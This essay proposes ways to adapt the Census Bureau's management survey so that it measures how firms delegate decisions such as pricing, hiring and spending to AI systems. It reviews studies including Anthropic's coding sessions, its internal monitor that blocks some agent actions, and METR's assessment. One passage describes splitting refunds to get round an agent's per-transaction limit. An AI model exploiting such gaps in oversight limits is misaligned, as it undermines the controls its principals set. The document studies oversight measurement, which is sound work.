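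No official survey seems to have started measuring in 2026 how often a person must approve an AI agent's actions. This year the OECD is repeating its surveys on how AI affects workers and employers, but they may not include the questions on algorithmic management. The Census Bureau's latest AI supplement had no question about approval.

### A guide for executives

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) addresses the subject directly, drawing on interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law. The researchers work at or with the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, which large companies fund. Their briefing sorts decisions by ambiguity (how far the data determine the answer) and risk (how much harm a wrong answer would do). Most of its examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand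 telecoms company that was using more than 50 AI agents in early 2026.

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Routine, such as choosing which customers a campaign will target. Advice: automate. | Consequential, such as upgrading a customer's plan. Advice: set limits, and have people monitor and handle exceptions. |
| High ambiguity | Exploratory, such as generating ideas for a campaign. Advice: let people experiment with AI. | Strategic, such as balancing demand and capacity in the network. Advice: people lead and AI supports them. |

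The matrix is advice on how companies should divide decisions, so it doesn't measure how they actually divide them. One NZ's own practice doesn't fully match it. Marketing staff still review the customer lists that an agent draws up, although this is the matrix's routine case. Agents resolve more than 60 percent of the questions customers send through the company's app, although this is an example from the consequential box. The company says that clear limits make automation safe there and that having a person answer everything would slow the service. Both choices seem reasonable, but a researcher who inferred AI authority from a decision's place in the matrix would get them backwards.

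Sebastian and colleagues also divide each decision into framing, acting and learning. Framing means defining the problem and its limits. Acting covers everything from gathering information and recommending a choice to authorizing it and carrying it out. Learning means checking the outcome and improving the system. This division is convenient for a manager planning a project, but "acting" is too broad for measurement because it would include both an AI that suggests a supplier and an AI that approves the payment.

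One NZ doesn't deploy an AI agent unless a named business owner is accountable for its results. For an agent that reconciled the accounts, the owner was the chief financial officer, while a finance specialist looked after it day to day. A survey could easily ask whether each system has such an owner, since respondents can look that up, unlike how much attention the owner gives the system.

The examples illustrate what a large company can do, but One NZ approved the material about itself, and nine companies can't represent the rest. MIT CISR's *Decision Rights, Autonomy, and Value in the Agentic AI Enterprise*, which describes the follow-on project, acknowledges that evidence on how to allocate decision rights to agents is limited. The researchers aim to interview three executives at each company, one each responsible for strategy, technology and people. Publishing how often the three disagreed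 about who decides would give a first estimate of how reliable such answers are. However, the project is recruiting only companies that already use or are trying out agents.

### Who decides in a coding session

Logs of what people and software do avoid some of the problems that memory and wording cause in surveys. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running programs on a person's instructions. The sessions came from roughly 235,000 users between October 2025 and April 2026.

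An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session. It sorted them into planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Then it attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

Reporting the two shares separately was wise, because a combined share depends on how finely the classifier divides the work. Suppose a session has 10 planning decisions and 10 execution decisions. At the average rates, the user makes 7 of the planning decisions and 2 of the execution decisions, or 45 percent of the total. If the classifier had divided the same execution work into 40 decisions, the user would have made 15 out of 50, or 30 percent, even though the session was the same. Any measure that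 reports the percentage of decisions made by AI has this weakness, because decisions vary in size. The MOPS avoids it by fixing the list of decisions in advance.

Anthropic also counted the actions Claude took between one instruction and the next, which averaged about ten. Claude took about 16 when it made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions. The number of actions therefore rose with Claude's share of the decisions, but not in proportion. People whom the classifier rated as experts at their task set off about 12 actions with each prompt, and novices about five. A long run without a check-in can therefore be a sign that the user knows exactly what to ask for, and not necessarily that she has lost control.

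An earlier Anthropic report tracked how long the agent ran and how often users approved its actions automatically. Automatic approval is the clearer sign of delegation, since the user has chosen to let the agent act without reviewing each action. Manual approval is harder to interpret because the user may not have read the request.

The June study covers only interactive sessions, so its biggest omission is use with no person present, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. If a company runs Claude overnight on a schedule, the data omit the sessions in which the company delegates most. Anthropic's Economic Index for January 2026 does include requests that other companies' software sends to Claude. For that index, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer questions about anonymized transcripts to measure how much autonomy people gave it.

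Using a model to rate its own sessions makes it practical to repeat the measurement hundreds of thousands of times, but it also makes errors hard to find. In the coding study, the classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions and were mostly consistent with the automatic logs, but Anthropic cautions that many sessions are too long and complex to check against human labels. If the models share a tendency to credit the user with choices that Claude made, comparing their ratings won't reveal the error.

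### How much of its research Claude "leads"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives figures on how much of the company's own AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The headline figure is that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February.

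The levels come from a scale by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. It runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no person is involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the upper levels mean the following:

- AL3, "collaborates": AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction;
- AL4, "leads": AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises;
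- AL5: AI finds the problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use by itself.

More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5. At least 64 percent was therefore at AL3. A figure for "AL3 or above" is easy to misunderstand. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives about 90 percent as the share of work on which Claude "collaborates", which merges AL3 and AL4.

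The definition gives AI less authority than the word "leads" suggests. A person still chooses the problem by writing the prompt, and supervision could mean almost anything, from rejecting three versions before accepting a fourth to accepting the first one unread. On the 1978 scale, the same AL4 task could be at level 5 if a researcher has to approve the result before it takes effect and at level 7 if she only hears about it. The index mainly records who does the work. It is a better measure than the share of code AI writes because it accounts for how closely people direct the work, but it leaves out ratification.

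The figures on oversight give a better idea of who ratifies decisions. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and an online monitor checked every action before it took effect. Mint reports that the monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A separate system reviewed activity afterwards and passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. Prior approval of these small technical steps is now automatic, but people do more than review those 50 cases, since the monitor's designers set its limits and researchers supervise their own agents. The 26 percent figure would be the same if people had approved every action by hand.

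Anthropic reported all of these figures itself. It builds the system, holds the records and chose how to rate them, using Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges two weaknesses, the lack of a standard method across AI companies and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-produced work. The direction of any bias is unclear, because a large figure could help the company impress investors or support its case for slowing AI development, while a small one could reassure regulators.

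Outside evaluators have since had access to the company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This outside check is better than none, but readers have to take much of it on trust. The Census Bureau also keeps individual plants' answers confidential, but it publishes its questions and lets approved researchers analyse the answers.

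### Comparison with the MOPS

None of these measures would have recorded that software set the price of a box in Ohio. The surveys with the best samples cover how software manages workers, and the most detailed records cover programming. Pay is the only decision in the MOPS index that resembles anything on the OECD list, which includes tools that reward good performance.

| Measure | Type of decision | Unit | Who reports | Representativeness | Repetition |
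|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPS items on authority | Hiring, large pay rises, new products, prices, advertising and capital spending | Manufacturing plant | Plant manager or a colleague | Large official sample of US plants, without small and medium-sized single-site companies; plants that share a site with headquarters skip the items | 2010, 2015 and 2021, with changes to the form |
| Scales of automation or autonomy | Any task a system performs | One system | Designer, auditor or researcher | No sample | Only if someone grades the system again |
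| OECD employer survey | Instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers | Firm | Mid-level manager | Representative data for six countries | One published round |
| AIM-WORK, reported by Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | Digital monitoring and algorithmic management | Person | Members of the public | Working-age population of 27 EU countries | One round, 2024–2025 |
| Interviews by Sebastian and colleagues | Any business decision, sorted by ambiguity and risk | Decision or use of AI | Executives | Nine companies | Follow-on interviews planned |
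| Anthropic study of coding sessions | Planning and execution in programming and related work | Session | AI classifier run by the developer | Interactive users of one product | Seven months of records; updates planned |
| Anthropic research index | Work on AI research and development, not separate decisions | Share of one company's work | The company, from internal records | One company | February and August 2026; regular publication planned |

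## Rewriting the decentralization questions for AI

Adding the answer "by an AI system" to the MOPS items on where decisions are made would be the simplest way to record that software made a decision, such as setting a price, but it would make the items less useful for measuring decentralization. The 2021 form had already gathered those items into a single table, so the change would add one column.

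### Why one more answer doesn't work

The existing answers are places in the chain of command, whereas "an AI system" is a kind of decision-maker with no place in that chain. The box company's pricing system might set prices for boxes made in Ohio while running on a supplier's computers in Virginia, within limits that people at headquarters in Chicago chose. If the question allowed only one answer, the Ohio manager could truthfully choose either "only at headquarters" or "by an AI system", but either answer would leave out the other's role in setting prices.

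Adding "by an AI system" as an answer would also distort the results for the existing answers. Suppose 40 of 100 plants set their own prices and headquarters sets them for the other 60. Software then takes over pricing at 5 of the 40 and 25 of the 60, and whoever set the prices before now controls the software. If all 30 of these plants choose "by an AI system", 35 plants still report setting prices themselves and 35 still report that headquarters does. Among plants that report one or the other, the share setting their own prices has risen from 40 to 50 percent. Pricing looks more decentralized, although no company has moved control of it from headquarters to a plant.

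Giving the new answer a score wouldn't help, because software has no sensible place on a scale that runs from headquarters to the plant.

### Two ways to record the decision-maker

One solution keeps the existing questions about where decisions are made and follows each with a second question about who or what made the final choice. The Ohio manager could then answer "headquarters" to the first and "software" to the second. The location question would need a new instruction for cases like hers, such as "If software made the decision, mark the location of the people who can change its limits or switch it off," so that the answer still shows where human authority over prices lies.

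The other repair requires only one new tick box, adding "an AI system" to the answers for item 26, which asks who chose what data the plant collects. The option seems to fit there because the question begins with "who", every plant answers it, and the existing answers already include government regulations, which are not a person.

But item 26 covers only the choice of data, which matters less to most companies than prices or pay. Respondents could also easily misread the new box. A plant that installs vibration sensors because its maintenance software needs the readings might tick "an AI system", just as it would tick "government regulations" for an emissions log, even though the software only created a need for the data and didn't choose anything.

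Rewriting item 26 to cover prices would expose a bigger problem, because respondents tick every answer that applies. Imagine three plants:

- in Erie, software proposes every price and the manager approves or rejects it;
- in Canton, software prices the small orders and the manager prices the large ones;
- in Lima, the manager looks at the software's forecasts and then picks a price herself.

All three would tick both "managers at this establishment" and "an AI system". Only Canton has delegated any prices to AI.

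The second question is therefore the better repair, even though it adds five items where the other adds one box. It shouldn't offer only "a person" and "an AI system" as answers, however. A manager who approves prices without reading them would tick "a person", and so would one who studies each of them. Answers that describe the procedure are more informative and leave less to the respondent's judgement:

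- no AI system played a part;
- an AI system gave information or suggestions, and a person made the decision;
- an AI system proposed a decision, which took effect only after a person approved it;
- an AI system's decision took effect, and a person then checked each one and could reverse it;
- an AI system's decision took effect, and no person checked each one.

The answers are ordered similarly to the levels in the automation scales. A person decides every case in the first three, and the last two describe delegation to AI.

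Those last two options have to mention checking. If they differed only in whether a person "can reverse" a decision, nearly every company with automated pricing would say that someone can, because the Chicago office can always send out a new price list. Companies differ more in whether anybody looks at the prices.

### From the old items to new ones

The filter, item 17, should apply only to the questions about place. A company whose head office is at its only plant has no authority to divide between sites, but it can let software set its prices as easily as any other company can. Excluding it from the AI questions would needlessly lose information. The change would be easy to make, since the U.S. Census Bureau now runs the survey entirely online and the form hides questions that earlier answers make irrelevant. Also, if a respondent misunderstood the filter, the plant would lose its place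 score but keep its AI score. The change wouldn't bring in the roughly 187,000 small and medium-sized single-site companies that never receive the survey, which make up 64 percent of the establishments from which the bureau draws its sample.

Item 18, on hiring, can keep the phrase "permanent full-time employees", but "hiring" covers both rejecting applicants and making offers. Companies are probably more willing to let software reject an applicant than to let it hire one. A manager who chooses from a shortlist could truthfully report that a person made the hiring decision, even if software had already rejected everyone else. The AI version should therefore ask about rejections "at any stage", because some respondents might otherwise think only of people they had interviewed.

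The 10 percent threshold in item 19 could hide software's role in setting pay. A tool that gives most employees rises of between 2 and 4 percent would never reach the threshold, even if it set every ordinary rise in the plant. The new version should therefore cover rises of any size. The likely mistake is counting a payroll program that applies a fixed union scale, and a definition can reduce that risk. McElheran and colleagues report that when the 2021 form described predictive analytics separately, people in testing found it easier to distinguish self-learning systems from statistical models and older rule-based programs.

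Item 20, on new products, needs little rewriting, but an engineer who used AI to design a box might report that AI decided to introduce it. Using the words "whether to introduce" would help prevent this mistake. The item also needs an answer option for plants that introduced no products that year, since many don't. Few companies are likely to let software launch a product by itself, so if the Census Bureau had room for only seven questions, this would be the one to drop.

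The pricing decisions in item 21 include both the policy and the price. People in Chicago may set a 12 percent margin while software calculates what each customer pays, and a respondent thinking about the margin would say that people decide. The new item should refer specifically to setting the price of an existing product. It also needs a rule for plants that set prices in different ways for different customers. The easiest rule is to give the answer that fits the most decisions, although that ignores how much revenue each decision covers.

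The broad wording of item 22 would make delegation look too common in advertising, which is the opposite of the problem with hiring. A company that buys online advertising usually lets the platform's software choose who sees each advertisement. A plant spending $200 a month this way could report that AI makes its advertising decisions with nobody checking. Asking who divides the advertising budget between products or outlets would avoid counting the platform's choices as the company's.

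### The largest amount software can spend

Item 23, on capital purchases, is the closest match to what an AI survey needs. The AI version would ask for the largest single purchase that an AI system had permission to make without a person's approval.

The new question should cover all purchases, since companies are more likely to let software order supplies than capital equipment. It also needs an answer of zero to separate companies that don't let AI spend money from those that do. The Census Bureau removed that answer from item 23 during testing. Finally, the question needs an option for companies that let software buy things but never set a limit. Without that option, those respondents might tick the highest band, or skip the question because they have no figure to give.

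Without the words "that purchase," some respondents would likely mistake approval of a contract for approval of each order under it. Suppose the plant's buyer signs a yearly contract for ink, and software then decides the timing and size of each order. The buyer could say that a person approved all the spending, but nobody approved the individual orders, so they should count as the software's decisions.

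A spending limit is easier to check than a judgement about influence because it is set in the purchasing software or written in a company policy, and two people who look it up should report the same number. An auditor could also compare it with the order log, where a single unapproved order for $7,000 would disprove a reported limit of $5,000. If a manager reports that AI had "moderate influence" over purchasing, no record could show that she was wrong. In its justification for the 2021 survey, the U.S. Census Bureau told the government's paperwork reviewers that the survey asks for information of a kind "normally carried in company records", which describes a spending limit better than it describes most questions about authority.

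The answer still shows only what the company permits. A buyer might approve every order anyway, giving the software less authority in practice than the limit suggests. The opposite error is more serious. The software can have more authority than the limit suggests, because a limit on each purchase does not limit the total. The Next Web's *Why businesses need clearer limits before AI agents are authorized to act* describes a hypothetical example from Madhuri Chandoor, the founder of a company that sells security for AI systems. An AI agent may issue refunds of up to $50 without review, and a customer who wants $500 gets around the limit by asking for ten refunds of $50.

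The same effect can occur even when no one is trying to evade a rule. The Ohio plant's purchasing software stays within its $5,000 limit on each order, yet its small orders add up to $900,000 a year. The survey should therefore include a follow-up question about whether there is also a limit on total spending over a day, week or month.

Chandoor's $50 is invented, and the surveys of what companies do with AI agents describe approval rules in words, without dollar amounts. They suggest that many companies separate what an agent may do alone from what needs a person. The consulting firm Bain received 951 responses to its 2026 survey on automation and AI. In 38 percent of cases, the usual arrangement required a person to approve what agents did. Another 32 percent let agents work within set limits and brought in a person for exceptions, and 7 percent ran fully autonomous agents.

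However, companies in the middle group may have no figure to report. Bain explains that a person steps in when the agent meets something it can't handle confidently. This limit depends on the agent's confidence, so the same agent might place an $80,000 order by itself and refer a $300 one to the buyer. The spending question wouldn't measure this, although the item on how often people intervene might partly reflect it.

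Chief financial officers at large companies were more cautious in a July 2025 survey reported by PYMNTS (2025), a publisher of research on payments. Among those whose companies already used or were piloting agents, 43 percent would give them "moderate" access to systems with human approval, and none would allow substantial or full autonomy. These adopters were about 12 percent of the companies, so the percentages may rest on few answers. The answers also reflect what finance chiefs would allow, which may differ from what their sales or purchasing departments have already set up.

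Many companies may choose the answer for having no set limit. Deloitte found that about 80 percent of the organizations in its 2026 survey lacked mature governance for AI agents, which includes clear boundaries on the decisions agents can make independently. Deloitte sells advice on AI, and a company can set some limits without having mature governance, so the share with no limit at all is probably much lower, though unlikely to be negligible.

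### Who should fill it in

No single person at a plant is likely to know all of this. The controller should know the spending limit, and the person who runs hiring should know whether anyone reads the rejected applications. If headquarters bought the pricing software, perhaps nobody at the plant knows how it works.

McElheran and colleagues describe the respondents as mostly plant managers who have been in the job for more than five years. They argue that companies are unlikely to have hired such people for their knowledge of AI. A plant manager may not know the software's settings. The U.S. Census Bureau, however, used an accountant's hourly wage, $39.26, to estimate the 2021 survey's cost to businesses, and an accountant may not know how closely people follow those settings.

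The online system offers a way round this, because respondents can share access with colleagues. The Census Bureau could keep sending the module to the plant and let the respondent there pass the pricing and advertising items to someone at headquarters. The form should then record the job and location of whoever answered each item, so analysts can check whether respondents at headquarters and at plants give systematically different answers.

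Every item also needs a "don't know" option, which analysts should treat as missing data and never as "no AI". Even senior technology staff may need it. The Next Web reports on an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Seventy percent said that teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it.

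Managers won't know about some uses of AI. McElheran and colleagues discuss "shadow AI", tools that employees use without telling anyone, and think it was a small problem for the factory systems they studied in 2021. It is probably a larger problem now, but it should mostly affect the answer about information and suggestions. A sales clerk can ask a chatbot for a price without anyone finding out, but software that issues prices by itself only works once somebody connects it to the company's order system.

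The bureau has used testing to settle this kind of question before. For the hospital version of the survey, it interviewed 18 chief nursing officers and 13 chief financial officers and confirmed that the nursing officers should respond, according to *Developing Content for the Management and Organizational Practices Survey-Hospitals (MOPS-HP)* (2021). In a similar test for AI, the bureau could put the same questions to the plant manager, the controller and the person at headquarters who looks after the software, and compare their answers.

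### A draft module

The eight questions here are illustrative, and nobody has tested them on respondents. They would follow the existing questions on where decisions are made, and every plant in the survey would answer them, including plants at the same site as headquarters.

The module would open with the definition of AI from the 2021 form. McElheran and colleagues note that this definition is close to the one in the European Union's AI Act. The Act adds that such systems operate "with varying levels of autonomy". Omitting those words suits this module, which is meant to measure autonomy. The 2021 definition covers only systems that learn, so it excludes a spreadsheet that reorders pulp when stock falls to a fixed level, even if nobody checks the orders. Including such programs would make the results harder to compare with the 2021 figures on AI use.

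All the questions refer to the last calendar year. Items 1 to 5 share a question and a set of answers.

| Item | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hiring | Which answer describes the largest number of decisions to reject applicants for permanent full-time jobs, at any stage? | No AI system played a part. / An AI system gave information or suggestions, and a person made the decision. / An AI system proposed a decision, which took effect only after a person approved it. / An AI system's decision took effect, and a person then checked each one and could reverse it. / An AI system's decision took effect, and no person checked each one. / There were no such decisions. / Don't know. |
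| 2. Pay | The same, for decisions to give an individual employee a pay increase of any size | As item 1 |
| 3. New products | The same, for decisions on whether to introduce a new product | As item 1 |
| 4. Prices | The same, for decisions on the price of an existing product | As item 1 |
| 5. Advertising | The same, for decisions on how to divide the advertising budget between products or outlets | As item 1 |
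| 6. Spending | (a) What was the largest single purchase that an AI system had permission to make for this establishment without a person approving that purchase? (b) Did a limit also apply to its total purchases over a day, week or month? | (a) None: no AI system had this permission. / Less than $1,000. / At least $1,000 but less than $10,000. / At least $10,000 but less than $100,000. / At least $100,000 but less than $1 million. / $1 million or more. / An AI system had this permission, with no set limit. / Don't know. (b) Yes. / No. / Does not apply. / Don't know. |
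| 7. Interventions | Choose the type of decision in items 1 to 6 that an AI system proposed or made most often, and write it here. About what share of these did a person reject, change or reverse? | None. / Under 1%. / 1% to 4%. / 5% to 19%. / 20% or more. / No AI system proposed or made any. / Don't know. |
| 8. Rules | For the same type of decision, who had permission to change the limits on what the AI system could do? Mark all that apply. | Managers at this establishment. / Managers at headquarters. / Managers at other establishments. / Engineers or computing staff. / The outside supplier of the system. / The AI system itself. / Nobody. / Does not apply. / Don't know. |

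Item 7 is a tick-box version of the WMS interviewers' follow-up question on how often headquarters refuses a plant's hires. It covers refusals before a decision takes effect as well as overrides afterwards, so that it can identify managers who approve everything. It asks for a share rather than a count because 50 reversals would be a lot for software that set 100 prices but almost nothing for software that set 100,000.

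Some plants could get the share for item 7 from a log, and others would have to guess. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* already allow reasonable estimates where exact calendar-year figures would be expensive to produce. A low share would still be ambiguous, because the software may be good, the manager may not be checking it, or reversing a price may cost more than the mistake. Item 7 should therefore be reported alongside the scores but not counted in them.

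The tick-all format of item 26 suits item 8 because several answers can be true at once. Item 8 separates headquarters from the company's other plants, a distinction one manager in the 2015 tests had wanted. Respondents could confuse permission with technical access, since computing staff often have the access to change a limit but not the authority. Testers would need to find out whether "had permission" is clear enough.

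The questionnaire has no opening question on whether the plant uses AI at all, because a wrong "no" would remove the plant from all eight items. The headquarters filter has the same weakness. People also seem to recognise AI more easily when they think about a particular task, and the 2021 survey relied on this when it asked about maintenance, logistics and four other functions one by one. An opening question would save time, since McElheran and colleagues found no AI in most plants in 2021, and without one such plants have to tick "no AI system played a part" up to five times.

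Testing would probably shorten the module. The U.S. Census Bureau tested the 2021 form on 36 people, in two rounds of 18, and as a result split large tables into smaller questions and reduced the number of answer choices. Items 1 to 5 have 35 boxes in total, so the online form should show one decision at a time. If people can't tell a suggestion from a proposal, the bureau could merge those two answers with little loss, since a person decides each case either way. It should keep approval beforehand and checking afterwards as separate answers, because delegation to AI begins when people check decisions only afterwards.

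### One plant, two scores

To see how the answers would work together, suppose the Ohio plant hires its own staff, using software that proposes which applicants to reject and a supervisor who approves the list. The plant shares decisions on large pay rises with headquarters in Chicago. Headquarters decides on new products and advertising, and uses software to propose how to divide the advertising budget. It also controls the pricing software, whose prices take effect without anyone checking each one. The plant may spend up to $50,000 on equipment without approval from headquarters, and its purchasing software may spend up to $5,000 without a person's approval.

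The place score uses the simple 0-to-1 method, in which a higher number means more authority for the plant. The AI score also spaces its answers evenly. The five answers in items 1 to 5 are scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In item 6, scores rise in steps of 0.2 from 0 for no permission to 1 for $1 million or more. Permission with no set limit also scores 1.

| Decision | Where the company decides | Place score | What the AI system does | AI score |
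|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Only at the plant | 1 | Proposes rejections, which a person approves | 0.5 |
| Pay | Both | 0.5 | Nothing | 0 |
| New products | Only at headquarters | 0 | Nothing | 0 |
| Prices | Only at headquarters | 0 | Decides, and no person checks each price | 1 |
| Advertising | Only at headquarters | 0 | Proposes a division of the budget, which a person approves | 0.5 |
| Spending | Up to $50,000 without headquarters | 0.5 | Up to $5,000 without a person | 0.4 |
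| Average | | 0.33 | | 0.40 |

The plant would report 0.33 for authority between sites and 0.40 for authority between people and AI. The rows match only loosely because the existing pay item covers large rises, the new one covers all rises, and the two spending items cover different kinds of purchase.

An AI score of 0.40 doesn't mean that software makes 40 percent of the plant's decisions. Even spacing can also rank plants in a questionable order. A plant where software advised on all five decisions but never spent money would score 1.25 ÷ 6, or 0.21, even though the software decided nothing. A plant that let software set every price unchecked, and used no other AI, would score lower, at 1 ÷ 6, or 0.17. Analysts should therefore also publish how many of the five decisions each plant has delegated to AI, which is one for the Ohio plant.

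When a respondent skips a question because of an earlier answer, the U.S. Census Bureau counts the skipped question as zero in the management score. If the place score used the same rule, a plant with its head office on site would look completely centralized. Such a plant should get an AI score but no place score.

It is tempting to average the two scores into a single measure of how much headquarters has let go. Suppose that a year earlier the Ohio manager had set the prices herself, and everything else was the same. Her plant would have scored 1 for place and 0 for AI on pricing, instead of 0 and 1. Here is what each measure would show:

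| | Place score | AI score | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager sets prices at the plant | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Headquarters' software sets prices | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The manager has lost control of her prices to software in Chicago, and the combined index hasn't moved.

A different formula could measure only the authority left to people at the plant, by multiplying the place score for each decision by one minus its AI score. The Ohio plant's pricing score would then fall from 1 to 0, reflecting the manager's loss of authority. But it would also fall to 0 if a team in Chicago had taken over pricing without using any software. An analyst could tell from the score that the manager no longer set prices, and would have to check the separate answers to find out whether another person did.

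## Where the comparison between plant managers and AI systems fails

The draft module treats an AI system as something that can take over a decision, much as a plant manager takes one over from headquarters. The case for adapting the survey in this way rests on four premises:

1. The existing items measure how a company divides authority.
2. They can do this because they name concrete decisions, such as hiring and pricing.
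3. An AI system can occupy the plant manager's place in those decisions.
4. The person filling in the form can see when it does.

If all four premises hold, rewritten items should record how companies divide authority between people and AI. The premises about the existing survey hold up fairly well, but those about AI are weaker.

### Authority and named decisions

The existing items seem to measure authority and not just paperwork, although individual answers can be hard to interpret. A respondent who ticks "only at headquarters" may mean only that head office issues the price list, and two managers at the same firm often describe its delegation differently. But Bloom and colleagues found more delegation where people trust one another more, and decentralized firms coped better with the recession. A record of who issues the price list would be unlikely to show either pattern.

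That evidence concerns how people divide authority among themselves, so new items about AI would need separate testing. For example, researchers could compare the answers with invoices. Plants that report letting AI set prices without human review should change their prices more often than other plants, including outside office hours. If they don't, the respondents have probably misunderstood the question.

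Naming a decision is a problem because one name can cover thousands of cases. The first question on the 2010 form was about what happened when a production problem arose, and respondents could give only one answer for each year. Buffington and colleagues report that people in testing objected that they didn't handle every problem the same way, but the Census Bureau kept the single answer. Pick and Brennan similarly found that people at small plants that make products to each customer's specification had difficulty generalizing from one job to the next.

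When people make the decisions, a single survey answer about who decides is usually good enough, because one person or office tends to handle most cases of the same kind. Software makes it easier to divide those cases more finely. A company can send small orders to a program and large ones to a buyer, or let the program decide only the cases where its confidence is high.

Leaving the decisions unnamed would still be worse. If the question were how much authority AI has at the plant, one manager would think of prices and another of the shift rota, and nobody could compare their answers. Naming the decision gets them to answer about the same thing, but it doesn't settle how to add up the cases.

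### Taking the manager's place

The Census Bureau's definition of a manager doesn't fit software. The form defines a manager as "someone who has employees reporting directly to them", who meets those employees regularly and may be involved in their pay and promotion. Buffington and colleagues report that an earlier draft required involvement in pay and promotion. The bureau loosened it because many managers, particularly in unionized plants, have no say in either. The looser version still requires direct reports, and a pricing system has none.

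The mismatch matters for the index, even though a decision right doesn't require a staff. A plant manager typically has some say in hiring, pay, products, prices, advertising and spending, so an average of the six items describes one person's standing in the company. The Ohio plant's AI score of 0.40 averages the authority of what may be four unrelated programs that separately reject applicants, set prices, divide the advertising budget and buy supplies. Buying a hiring program gives the pricing program no more authority, whereas a manager who wins control of hiring may well gain influence over pay too.

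Software also differs from managers because a company can copy it. A company with 40 plants has 40 managers, who make different mistakes. If it installs one pricing program everywhere, the survey records 40 plants with AI pricing, but a single fault could affect all of them at once. An analyst who treated those plants as 40 independent cases of delegation would count one decision by headquarters 40 times.

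For any single decision, however, a program can completely replace the manager. If the program sets the price of a box, as the manager used to, the customer gets the same kind of invoice. The comparison therefore works for each item separately but not for the average of the six, which is a good reason to publish the answers for each decision and treat a plant's overall AI score as a rough summary. The survey could also collect the name of each program's supplier to show how many plants depend on the same one.

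### What the respondent can see

Everyone at a plant knows who the plant manager is, but software is easier to overlook. People also tend to think first of their own work. Pick and Brennan found that accountants who read the word "data" immediately thought of financial data, unless the interview had begun with a discussion of manufacturing. An accountant who fills in the AI module may likewise remember the program that matches invoices but forget the one that rejects job applicants.

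People can work from an algorithm's output without knowing it. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot in which a city gave its health inspectors lists of restaurants to visit, some of which algorithms had chosen. The city told the inspectors only that its data team had added restaurants that were more likely to have violations. An inspector could have honestly but wrongly reported that no AI system played a part in choosing the restaurants.

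The module deals with part of this problem by letting respondents consult colleagues or answer "don't know". This helps with questions about permissions, because somebody can look up what a program is allowed to do, but not with questions about attention, because companies rarely record how closely a manager reads what she approves.

### Cases that strain the answers

Suppose first that a model in Chicago sets the Ohio plant's prices. The plant would answer the old item with "only at headquarters", which would be correct under the survey's usual instructions. In its guidance for the hospital version, the U.S. Census Bureau tells people who can't find a suitable answer to choose the one that "most closely represents the situation". The company could therefore replace a six-person pricing team with a program without changing the Ohio plant's answer.

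The draft module would record the change if the respondent knew about it. But in this case the program replaced people at headquarters, and the plant manager had no control over prices. Unlike delegating to a plant manager, which moves authority away from headquarters, delegating to a program can keep authority there or even bring in more.

It can also be unclear who made a decision when people write a rule, such as a fixed 12 percent margin on materials, and software applies it to every case. A useful test is whether the person who wrote the rule could have worked out the answer from the same facts. With a fixed margin she could, so the decision was hers. But if the rule is "match our closest competitor" and a trained model judges which competitor is closest, the model has decided something, because she couldn't have worked out the answer herself. By the same test, a plant manager who follows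 headquarters' formula has no authority over prices, even if she enters every one.

A company knows that it employs a plant manager, but it may not recognize a supplier's decision-making software as AI. The box plant might sell surplus stock through an online marketplace that adjusts prices automatically. If the marketplace never mentions AI, the respondent will probably tick "no AI system played a part". The Census Bureau could reduce this error by first asking whether any software or outside service made the decision, and then whether that software or service learns from data. This would also bring in simple programs that the 2021 definition leaves out, so the bureau would have to report them separately.

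Software can also shape a decision that a person makes. In the invented hiring case, a system cut 60 applicants to three and the plant manager chose one. The old item records only that the plant did the hiring. The software made 57 of the 59 rejections and the manager made the only offer, but neither count measures how much each of them narrowed the choice.

One way to measure the narrowing is to count how many times each of them halved the field:

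- from 60 to 3, the software made log₂(60/3) = 4.3 halvings;
- from 3 to 1, the manager made log₂(3/1) = 1.6 halvings.

The software therefore did about 73 percent of the narrowing, assuming all 60 applicants were serious candidates. If 50 of them lacked a licence that the job required, anyone would have rejected them, and the software only cut ten candidates to three. That is 1.7 halvings, or 52 percent of the remaining narrowing. A respondent couldn't supply either percentage without going back through the applications. The module's question about rejections is cruder, but the answers would at least show that software did the early cutting.

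### How often people overrule software

The hardest case for the module is a manager who approves every recommendation without reading it. She would give the same answers as a careful manager with excellent software, even though her own software has the real authority.

Asking managers whether they read what they approve might not help, because few would like to admit that they don't. Buffington and colleagues report that some people in the 2010 tests recognised that promoting staff for their family connections would look bad. The evidence was inconsistent, and plants did choose some unflattering answers in the real survey, so the problem may be smaller than it sounds. Software logs would be better evidence. They could show, for example, that a manager approved 400 prices in 20 minutes, an average of three seconds each. Her company could also insert a few obviously wrong prices and see whether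 she stopped them.

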